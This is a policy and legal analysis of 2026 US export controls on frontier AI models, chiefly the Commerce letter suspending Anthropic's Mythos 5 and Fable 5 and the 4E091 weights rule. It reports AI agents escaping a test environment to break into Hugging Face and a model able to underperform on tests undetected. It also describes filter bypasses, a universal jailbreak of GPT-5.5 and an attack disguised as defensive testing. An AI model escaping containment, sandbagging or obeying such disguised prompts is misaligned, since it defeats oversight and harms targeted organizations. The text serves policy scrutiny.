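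BIS issued a policy statement on training AI models in May 2025, on the day it announced the end of the January 2025 rule. The statement added no new requirement but warned companies that the existing end-use rules could require a license for sending advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, transferring chips already abroad, or giving support as a US person. In each case, this applied only if the supplier knew that the chips or support would help train a model for a company headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement covered only training, so selling finished weights to such a company would have depended on the general rules in the table.

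Section 4817 of ECRA covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Subsection (a) requires several agencies to identify these technologies through a process that includes public notice and comment. Subsection (b) then requires Commerce to control the technologies identified. It allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a license. Congress therefore did foresee a letter under this section, but for technology already identified under subsection (a).

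### How an is-informed letter works

BIS can tell a single company by letter that it needs a license for particular transactions, even for an item that anyone else could export freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has done this fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, that it keeps the letters private, and that it often sends them before issuing a public rule.

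On 9 April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it would need a license to send its H20 chip to China "for the indefinite future", and the company took a charge of $5.5 billion. The only public record of the requirement was Nvidia's filing to investors, according to the National Law Review. The government reversed its decision that July, again without publishing anything, and sales resumed.

A letter takes effect as soon as the company receives it. BIS does not have to propose it, publish it or explain it to anyone else, and competitors with similar products are not bound by it. This suits cases where BIS learns that a particular shipment is about to reach a weapons program. The letter to Anthropic applied the same tool to a product used by a very large number of people.

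### Three days after release

Anthropic had shown an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend software and infrastructure. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to let the government examine frontier models before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing", as the law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

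Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with automatic filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had tested those filters with the US government, UK AISI and private firms for thousands of hours. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

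Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, also tested Fable and found a way of prompting it that got past the filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the findings and says it asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

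Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, reproduces the central sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to obtain an individual license to export, reexport or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter expressly included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in California. It warned of "prompt" criminal and civil penalties for violations. The maximum criminal penalty under ECRA includes 20 years in prison.

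According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

### From the partial exemption to the return of Fable

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex or to their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that the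 annex covered more than 100 companies and institutions. Fable, which was less powerful and had stronger filters, remained under the full restriction.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do, from a letter that Reuters had seen:

- detect and address security risks proactively
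- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Commerce kept the right to bring the license requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal.

Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, technical staff to help evaluators, computing power for government research, and quick warning of serious bypasses.

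### The standing of Mythos since July

Mythos 5 has needed no export license since 30 June. Lutnick's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, withdrew the requirement for all exports of both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored Mythos only to a set of US organizations at first, and said it was still coordinating with the government on adding others, including international partners.

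The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been negotiating for access since late May. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. UK AISI, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original, did not get 5.1 either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* recounts a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to UK AISI. British officials worried about a wider protectionist turn among American developers.

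Anthropic has not explained that decision, and the detailed terms of its commitments to Commerce are secret. The limits on Mythos are officially company policy, but outsiders can't tell how far they reflect Anthropic's own caution and how far they reflect what the government wants. Relations between the company and the government had improved by then. On 2 September, in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and added that the company had done what the government asked.

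### How serious was the bypass?

The government has never published its evidence. Its account comes mostly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his description of a "highly credible trusted partner" that had shown a bypass giving the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model and had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

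Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described something much smaller. It said the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them. The statement did not mention the exploit code that Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June. By then Anthropic had run the test on other models, and all eight it named, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

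If that is right, the bypass by itself gave an attacker nothing new. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. However, the public account of CAISI's agreement comes from Anthropic, which also chose the models for its comparison.

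The government had a better argument than the one Sacks made. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so the filters are most of what separates the public from a system that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release openly. A bypass found within three days of launch was reason to ask whether there were others, even if this one led only to routine work. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a "universal" bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It added that no developer can rule out narrow ones, and that treating each as grounds for a recall would stop new releases across the industry.

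Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He neither confirmed nor denied a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

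The choice of company also raised suspicion. In February the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar cyber skills. In August a federal judge threw out one of the two supply chain designations, and in September an appeals court upheld the other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). None of this proves a motive for the June letter, though the question would have been less important if a public standard had applied to every developer. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that there may have been a legitimate cybersecurity concern and argues against reading the order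 as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe.

### Is a model an item?

The letter cited two legal grounds: section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Both depend on something subject to export control being exported. The EAR control "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, think the letter may be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

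The weights are easy to classify because BIS had already called them technology in January 2025. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls. But Lutnick's use of "model" also seems to include the running service that answers customers. Under the statute, technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not say which controlled items these models were necessary for. The word "models" in the EAR's definition dates from 1996 at the latest and had nothing to do with AI.

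Which rules apply depends on what kind of item the model is. Section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR, but section 4817 covers only technology, and the deemed export rule excludes compiled programs. If a model is compiled software, as BIS's description of models as "software programs" might suggest, section 4817 does not cover it. The deemed export rule would not cover it either, which would leave a gap in the order on foreign staff in California.

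Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on section 734.7, the exclusion for published material, because Fable was so widely available. That argument seems weak for the model itself, because customers could buy answers but nobody outside Anthropic and its hosting partners could get a copy to pass on.

### Is giving access an export?

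An ordinary export requires an item to leave the country, and a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. When a customer in Toronto sends a prompt to Fable, a server sends back an answer, but the weights, architecture and code stay where they are.

BIS's earlier positions are hard to reconcile with calling this an export of the model. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules as long as no technology or source code was transferred. They were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote his letter. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control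 remote access. The November 2026 rule limited rented computing but still attached its license requirement to the chips.

Commerce could answer in two ways. First, it could point to distillation. If a rival can rebuild much of a model from its answers, selling those answers in bulk resembles handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that engineers can also recover source code from a compiled program, with difficulty, yet the EAR still leave compiled programs out of the deemed export rule. That objection is sound on the text of the rules but weaker on the facts, because distillation was already happening on a large scale. Even so, distillation could at most justify limiting bulk users, not cutting off a Canadian who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

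The other answer is that some outputs are themselves technology, as instructions for building an exploit may be under 4E001.c. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But the letter did not name any class of outputs, and a control on exploit-writing instructions would not cover most uses of Fable. To justify a total ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the controlled outputs, which depends on the disputed evidence about the bypass.

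The letter required a license to export the models. If answering prompts is not an export, Anthropic could in principle have kept both services running as long as it kept the weights away from foreign staff. Anthropic read the letter as covering all access, as does Mayer Brown. No sensible company would have tested the narrow reading under threat of prosecution and with an hour and a half to decide. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* makes the more basic criticism that Commerce took rules designed for separate transfers of an identifiable thing and applied them to a service that anyone can call at any time.

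### Can a military-intelligence risk support a worldwide ban?

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence use or user. It covers only a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter applied to every foreign person everywhere and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models served, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

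The risk is believable. Anthropic has reported Chinese military users of Claude, and Mayer Brown accepts that BIS's finding has some factual basis in the public record. The case for a worldwide rule is that access can be diverted to China through other countries. Chinese laboratories had already found ways around Anthropic's own ban on sales to China, so blocking only Chinese addresses would do little.

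That argument would also justify cutting off Americans, since the same users can pose as Americans. The letter left every US citizen and permanent resident free to use Fable with the reported flaw unfixed, but treated a British hospital's security team as a diversion risk. This mismatch was not visible in practice because Anthropic shut off access for everyone. "Specific exports" is also an odd description of all transactions with about 95% of the world's population. Mayer Brown calls such a requirement "without precedent".

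Section 4817(b)(1) has no list of countries, so it is the better foundation for a worldwide rule, but its weakness is procedural. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, since an is-informed letter does not need the sign-off of the State, Defense and Energy departments that a license does. His explanation does not address the agencies' earlier role under section 4817, which is to help decide whether something is an emerging technology. Commerce might say that an earlier exercise had identified AI in general, because BIS asked for public comments on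 emerging technologies, including AI, in 2018. It is doubtful whether that would cover a particular chatbot eight years later.

BIS had already relied on section 4817 for several published entries, including one in 2022 for software used to design the most advanced chips. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, but that is probably true only of letters. Under the section, Commerce need not require a license for a finished product that a company generally offers to its customers. Fable fits that description well, but Commerce may still require a license for it.

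The letter's legal basis looks strongest for the weights, including access to them by foreign employees, and weakest for ordinary customers. Yet the letter mostly affects customers, since very few people handle the weights. Rozenshtein, writing before the text was public, called the legal basis plausible but doubted that remote use was an export. The later analyses, written with access to the text, are more skeptical.

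### The lawsuit and what officials said afterwards

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, asking the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Some of its employees are in Canada, so the restriction would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality.

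Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions, exempts such materials from control to keep books, films and news moving across borders. ECRA has no general exemption of that kind, but section 4817, which Lutnick cited, bars Commerce from using that section to control technology that IEEPA exempts. Legion can therefore raise the argument against controls imposed under section 4817.

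Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed. The government can now argue that the case is moot, and Legion can point to the 30 June letter, which leaves open the option of reimposing them. No ruling on the merits seems to have followed. ECRA limits judicial review, so a plaintiff has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was unreasonable. Anthropic, which had the best claim, complied and negotiated.

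Kessler told the July hearing that he expected more rules on frontier releases and named the June executive order as the current framework. Under that order, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The framework is formally voluntary, but his answer gives developers a strong reason to take part. OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 launch to vetted partners at the government's request, though no letter to the company is known. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

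The damage abroad may last longer than the order did. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt its own AI companies as well as their customers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that strict controls generally push buyers toward inferior but available alternatives. Chinese open-weight models were an obvious alternative.

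### The letter beside 4E091

| | 4E091 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | a rule in the Federal Register | a private letter, which Bloomberg published four days later |
| Who it bound | any company with covered weights | Anthropic |
| Models | closed-weight models above 10^26 training operations, with exclusions | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name |
| What needed a license | moving or sharing the weights | the "models", which Anthropic took to mean all access |
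| API customers abroad | unaffected | cut off |
| Foreign employees in the US | permanent regular employees mostly exempt | included until 26 June for Mythos and 30 June for Fable |
| Exceptions | License Exception AIA | none at first, then a list of approved organizations |
| Notice | 120 days for most duties | about 90 minutes |
| License review | published policy, with presumptions | no published policy |
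| Reasons given | a long public preamble | brief, with the evidence unpublished |
| Comment and court review | comments after it took effect, little court review | no comments, little court review |
| Enforcement | never | from the first evening |

Lutnick's letter mainly affected customers, which 4E091 had not done. A developer could read 4E091 and plan around it months ahead. The letter's speed was an advantage if the danger was as urgent as the government believed, because a rule takes months to write and would have given attackers as much notice as everyone else.

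Commerce had a faster kind of public rule. Mayer Brown suggests the holding category 0Y521, a set of temporary ECCNs for items that BIS thinks need control but has not yet added to the permanent list. BIS used one in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. That rule took effect on publication, and BIS took comments afterwards. An entry lasts a year unless BIS extends it. BIS could have used one to describe the cyber abilities that worried it, and every developer would have seen the same text. BIS would have had to decide which abilities those were and whether GPT-5.5 had them too. The entry also would not have settled whether answering a prompt is an export.

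## Whether 4E091 would have restrained today's cyber-capable models

Officials restricted Mythos and Fable in the June 2026 letter because they feared what hackers could do with them. 4E091 could not have served the same purpose because it did not restrict API access, and the best-documented attackers who used frontier models worked through ordinary accounts, without a copy of the weights. If BIS had enforced the entry, it would have affected hacking mainly by restricting copies of the weights that developers stored or sold abroad.

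### What the strongest models can do

The best public evidence comes from UK AISI, which has models attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step range "The Last Ones". It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and its performance was still improving at that limit.

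UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, UK AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat that trend. The estimate is uncertain for the newest models because only six tasks in the set take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

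Both of these ranges were easy targets, with no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and UK AISI did not plant any route into it. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. A model starts with no login credentials and has to recover the main administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the research section.

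UK AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Range | Model | Published | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
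| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools as they went, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

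The test conditions made the models' attacks easier. A mistake in the range's router let them reach internal services that UK AISI had meant to put behind other machines. UK AISI had also turned off a Windows protection for stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation, and nobody was monitoring the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defense agency, warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

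OpenAI had already drawn its own conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. In August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first model at the Critical level of its safety framework. A model reaches that level in either of two ways:

- it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help
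- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In case the model had seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, but the UK results are consistent with its findings.

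In June, some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but it does not show that either model was harmless. The Zero Energy results also make it much harder to be generally skeptical about frontier models' hacking abilities.

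UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results are a good guide to what someone holding Astra's weights could get from it, but not to what an ordinary customer can get.

### How these abilities could reach an attacker

The answers below assume that BIS had enforced 4E091 unchanged from May 2025, and that the model had unpublished weights, took more than 10^26 operations to train, and did not qualify for the exclusion for weaker closed models. GPT-6 Astra very likely passed the compute threshold. There is no reliable public figure for the training compute of Mythos or GPT-5.5, and if either was below the threshold, 4E091 would not have covered it, however well it could hack.

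| Route | What 4E091 would have required | Different outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of a copy to a foreign company | a license or License Exception AIA | Yes, if the seller obeyed the rule |
| Storage on the developer's servers abroad | License Exception AIA with its security conditions, or a license | Fewer copies abroad, or better guarded ones |
| Theft from a US server | nothing | No, though later dealings in the copy would have been riskier |
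| Misuse through a hosted service | nothing | No |
| Open weights from a foreign laboratory | nothing | No |

The clearest case in which 4E091 would have made a difference is the sale of a copy of a Mythos-class model to, for example, a security company in Singapore. The developer would have needed a license, and BIS would have presumed denial. Since November 2026, the same sale has needed no license unless one of the remaining rules on buyers and uses applies.

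Developers store model weights abroad more often than they sell them, because they want servers near their customers. From January 2026, a developer would have had to bring each foreign data center up to the rule's security standard, apply for a license, or serve its foreign customers from the United States. These choices would have affected someone trying to steal the weights, but not a hacker with an account, who gets the same answers wherever the servers are.

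#### Theft

4E091 set no conditions for weights stored in the United States, so it would not have protected the copies a thief would most want. It would have had some effect after a theft, because sending the stolen file abroad would have been an unlicensed export, and General Prohibition 10 would then have applied to anyone who knowingly dealt in the copy. A cloud company in Frankfurt that knowingly ran the stolen model, or a business that knowingly bought a copy, would have risked US penalties. The government usually can't threaten these penalties over an EAR99 file, because sending one to most places breaks no export rule.

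This would probably have deterred a reputable company, but it would not have deterred an intelligence service that stole the model to run on its own chips. The service would then have had roughly what UK AISI tested, a model with no outside filters and nobody able to cut off access.

#### A hosted service

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does cyber work for the US government, calls this the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI.

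Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, four months after companies formally had to comply with 4E091. Enforcing it would have changed nothing, since the weights stayed on the company's servers and the attackers received only the model's answers and actions. The rules on military-intelligence users would not have helped much either, because they depend on what the supplier knows, and the operators had hidden who they were.

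The developer's own safeguards limit this route, but their record is mixed. UK AISI took six hours to develop a way of prompting GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its own set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the rest. Monitoring helps because a network attack like Zero Energy takes hours, which gives a provider time to notice it, whereas a thief running a private copy of the model faces no monitoring.

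#### Foreign open weights

Because 4E091 did not apply to published weights, a Chinese laboratory could have trained a model on chips subject to US rules and published its weights without asking BIS for a license.

Hackers face few obstacles in using these models. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but retrying a few times got past the refusals. A 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro at DeepSeek's own prices, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, although V4 Pro got less far. If open models keep trailing by the four to seven months that UK AISI measured, one with the abilities of GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. This is a projection, and the date could easily be too early.

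Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only at certain chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, since laboratories need them to develop models. Chinese government restrictions may be another. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on its own AI technology, including open-weight models, while the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List. A Chinese restriction on publication would do more to close this route than 4E091 could have.

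#### An attack without an attacker

One of the best-known intrusions of 2026 fits none of these routes. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had requested the attack, and it required no transfer of weights. In OpenAI's later simulation of the episode, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. An export control would do little to prevent such incidents, because the danger arises inside the laboratory that lawfully holds the model.

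### Whether the withdrawal left a gap

The claim that 4E091 would rarely have applied fits what is known about 2025 and 2026. *The Open Weight Paradox* objected early that the entry covered only a narrow class of models. BIS believed that leading developers held their weights closely, and they seem to have become more careful since. Anthropic has limited Mythos to selected organizations. OpenAI is offering Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to chosen testers at first, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it encrypts checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, and isolates its development systems more strictly. A leading laboratory has little reason to sell a copy of its weights, because it would lose that control and the income from its API.

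This argument relies on companies continuing to behave as they do now. A laboratory that runs short of money might sell its model weights. A foreign government might offer enough to get a model it can run on its own machines, as defense ministries commonly want. A smaller developer with less of a reputation to protect might train a model with more than 10^26 operations and sell the weights. BIS could still block each sale with an is-informed letter, but only if it learned of the sale in time, without a license application to alert it.

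The withdrawal therefore left a real but narrow gap. A willing seller can transfer model weights to a buyer that no other rule covers, and the legal tools against people who deal in stolen copies are weaker. The withdrawal did not expose hosted models to hackers, because 4E091 never protected them. Such a sale could do more harm now than in January 2025, when no model could finish even The Last Ones.

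Rare use is also a fairly weak argument for repeal, because a license requirement that seldom applies puts little burden on exporters. Most of the burden of 4E091 came from the conditions on foreign data centers and the limits on foreign staff. BIS could have kept the requirement for sales to outside companies and dropped the rest. The better argument against keeping it is that its threshold would have continued to cover closed models like Grok-3 that free Chinese models had probably overtaken.

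### Proposals for a standing control

#### A trigger based on cyber tests

A control could apply to models that pass a hacking test instead of models that took a certain amount of computing to train. It could be a temporary 0Y521 entry, as Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest on Mondaq, once BIS has identified the technical parameters that concern it. A related proposal in Just Security is to take a model-by-model approach, on the grounds that broad controls on open models would hurt American developers without doing much about foreign risks. Neither proposal sets out a test. A government laboratory would probably run each model on a fixed set of cyber ranges with its safeguards off, and models scoring above a certain level would require a license.

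The main objection is that the scores are noisy. The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the later version in 6 of 10, so the 95% confidence intervals for their true success rates are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. A legal threshold of 50% could not have reliably separated them. Zero Energy gives a much clearer result, since 12 successes in 12 runs put the true rate above about 74%, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But once the newest models always finish a range, it can't be used to rank later models, so the regulator would have to keep building harder ranges.

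A model might also hide its ability. When OpenAI's researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in a test without the monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this unprompted, but a developer seeking to avoid a license could train a model to underperform. BIS has not published a cyber-based entry for models. The nearest working example is OpenAI's Critical level, which the company defines and applies itself.

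#### Licensing access

The June letter, at least as Anthropic read it, required licenses for access to two models. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January 2026, might lead to a standing requirement of this kind. Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* explains that the bill's sponsors are targeting Chinese companies that use advanced chips in foreign data centers. Mayer Brown describes the bill more broadly, as allowing BIS to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Unpublished weights are subject to the EAR, so BIS could arguably use the law to require licenses for API access to models too.

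This probably would not have stopped the 2025 campaign, because people who disguise an intrusion as defensive testing will also lie on a customer form. The burden would fall mostly on honest foreign customers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the debate focuses too much on chips and too little on cloud services, APIs, identity checks and monitoring. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that miss their aims and relying more on the companies that provide access. The six-hour bypass of GPT-5.5 is a good reason not to rely on those companies alone, although a license requirement would not have strengthened OpenAI's filters.

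The bill was still not law in mid-November, according to WilmerHale. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to put stricter chip controls into the year-end defense bill, which might include some form of this one.

#### Security standards for stored weights

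The January 2025 rule came closest to a binding security standard for model weights, but only for copies abroad. RAND, a US research organization, had proposed a more general scheme in 2024 with five security levels, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. A regulator could require a given level for models above some capability threshold, wherever the developer stores the weights.

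Export law is a poor basis for requiring security measures, because keeping a file on a server in California is not an export. Any list of required measures also goes out of date quickly. Zero Energy had many of the protections such a list would include, and both Astra models got through them in every completed run. Nobody was monitoring its network, so a modern standard would probably have to emphasize detection and response more than keeping intruders out.

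No general federal standard for protecting stored weights is in force. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but it lets them choose the level of protection.

#### Express authority from Congress

The ENFORCE Act was the earliest serious attempt. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in May 2024 with members of both parties. It would have amended ECRA to give the Commerce Department express power over exports of AI systems that threaten national security. Its interim definition described those systems by what they could do, including automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. This definition was closer to a control triggered by cyber capability than anything in 4E091. The committee approved the bill the same month, but the full House never voted on it, and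 it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

BIS issued 4E091 under the existing statute, without waiting for new authority. Such authority therefore matters more for access, where BIS's power is in doubt, than for weights, which it can probably control already. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys the later bills, most of which are not export controls.

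| Bill | Main power | Would it stop a sale of weights abroad? | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act (McCaul, 2024) | export licenses for dangerous AI systems | Yes | lapsed |
| Remote Access Security Act | control of remote access | Not directly | passed the House |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | audits, incident reports and emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | Perhaps, through an emergency order | introduced June 2026, 11 co-sponsors |
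| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | shutdown orders after certain catastrophic incidents | No | sponsor plans to push for it |
| SAFE AI Act (Warner) | testing and verification led by NIST | No | part of a framework released in July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | bar on releasing superintelligence and a pause on advanced development | Yes, for models that meet the definition | introduced September 2026 |

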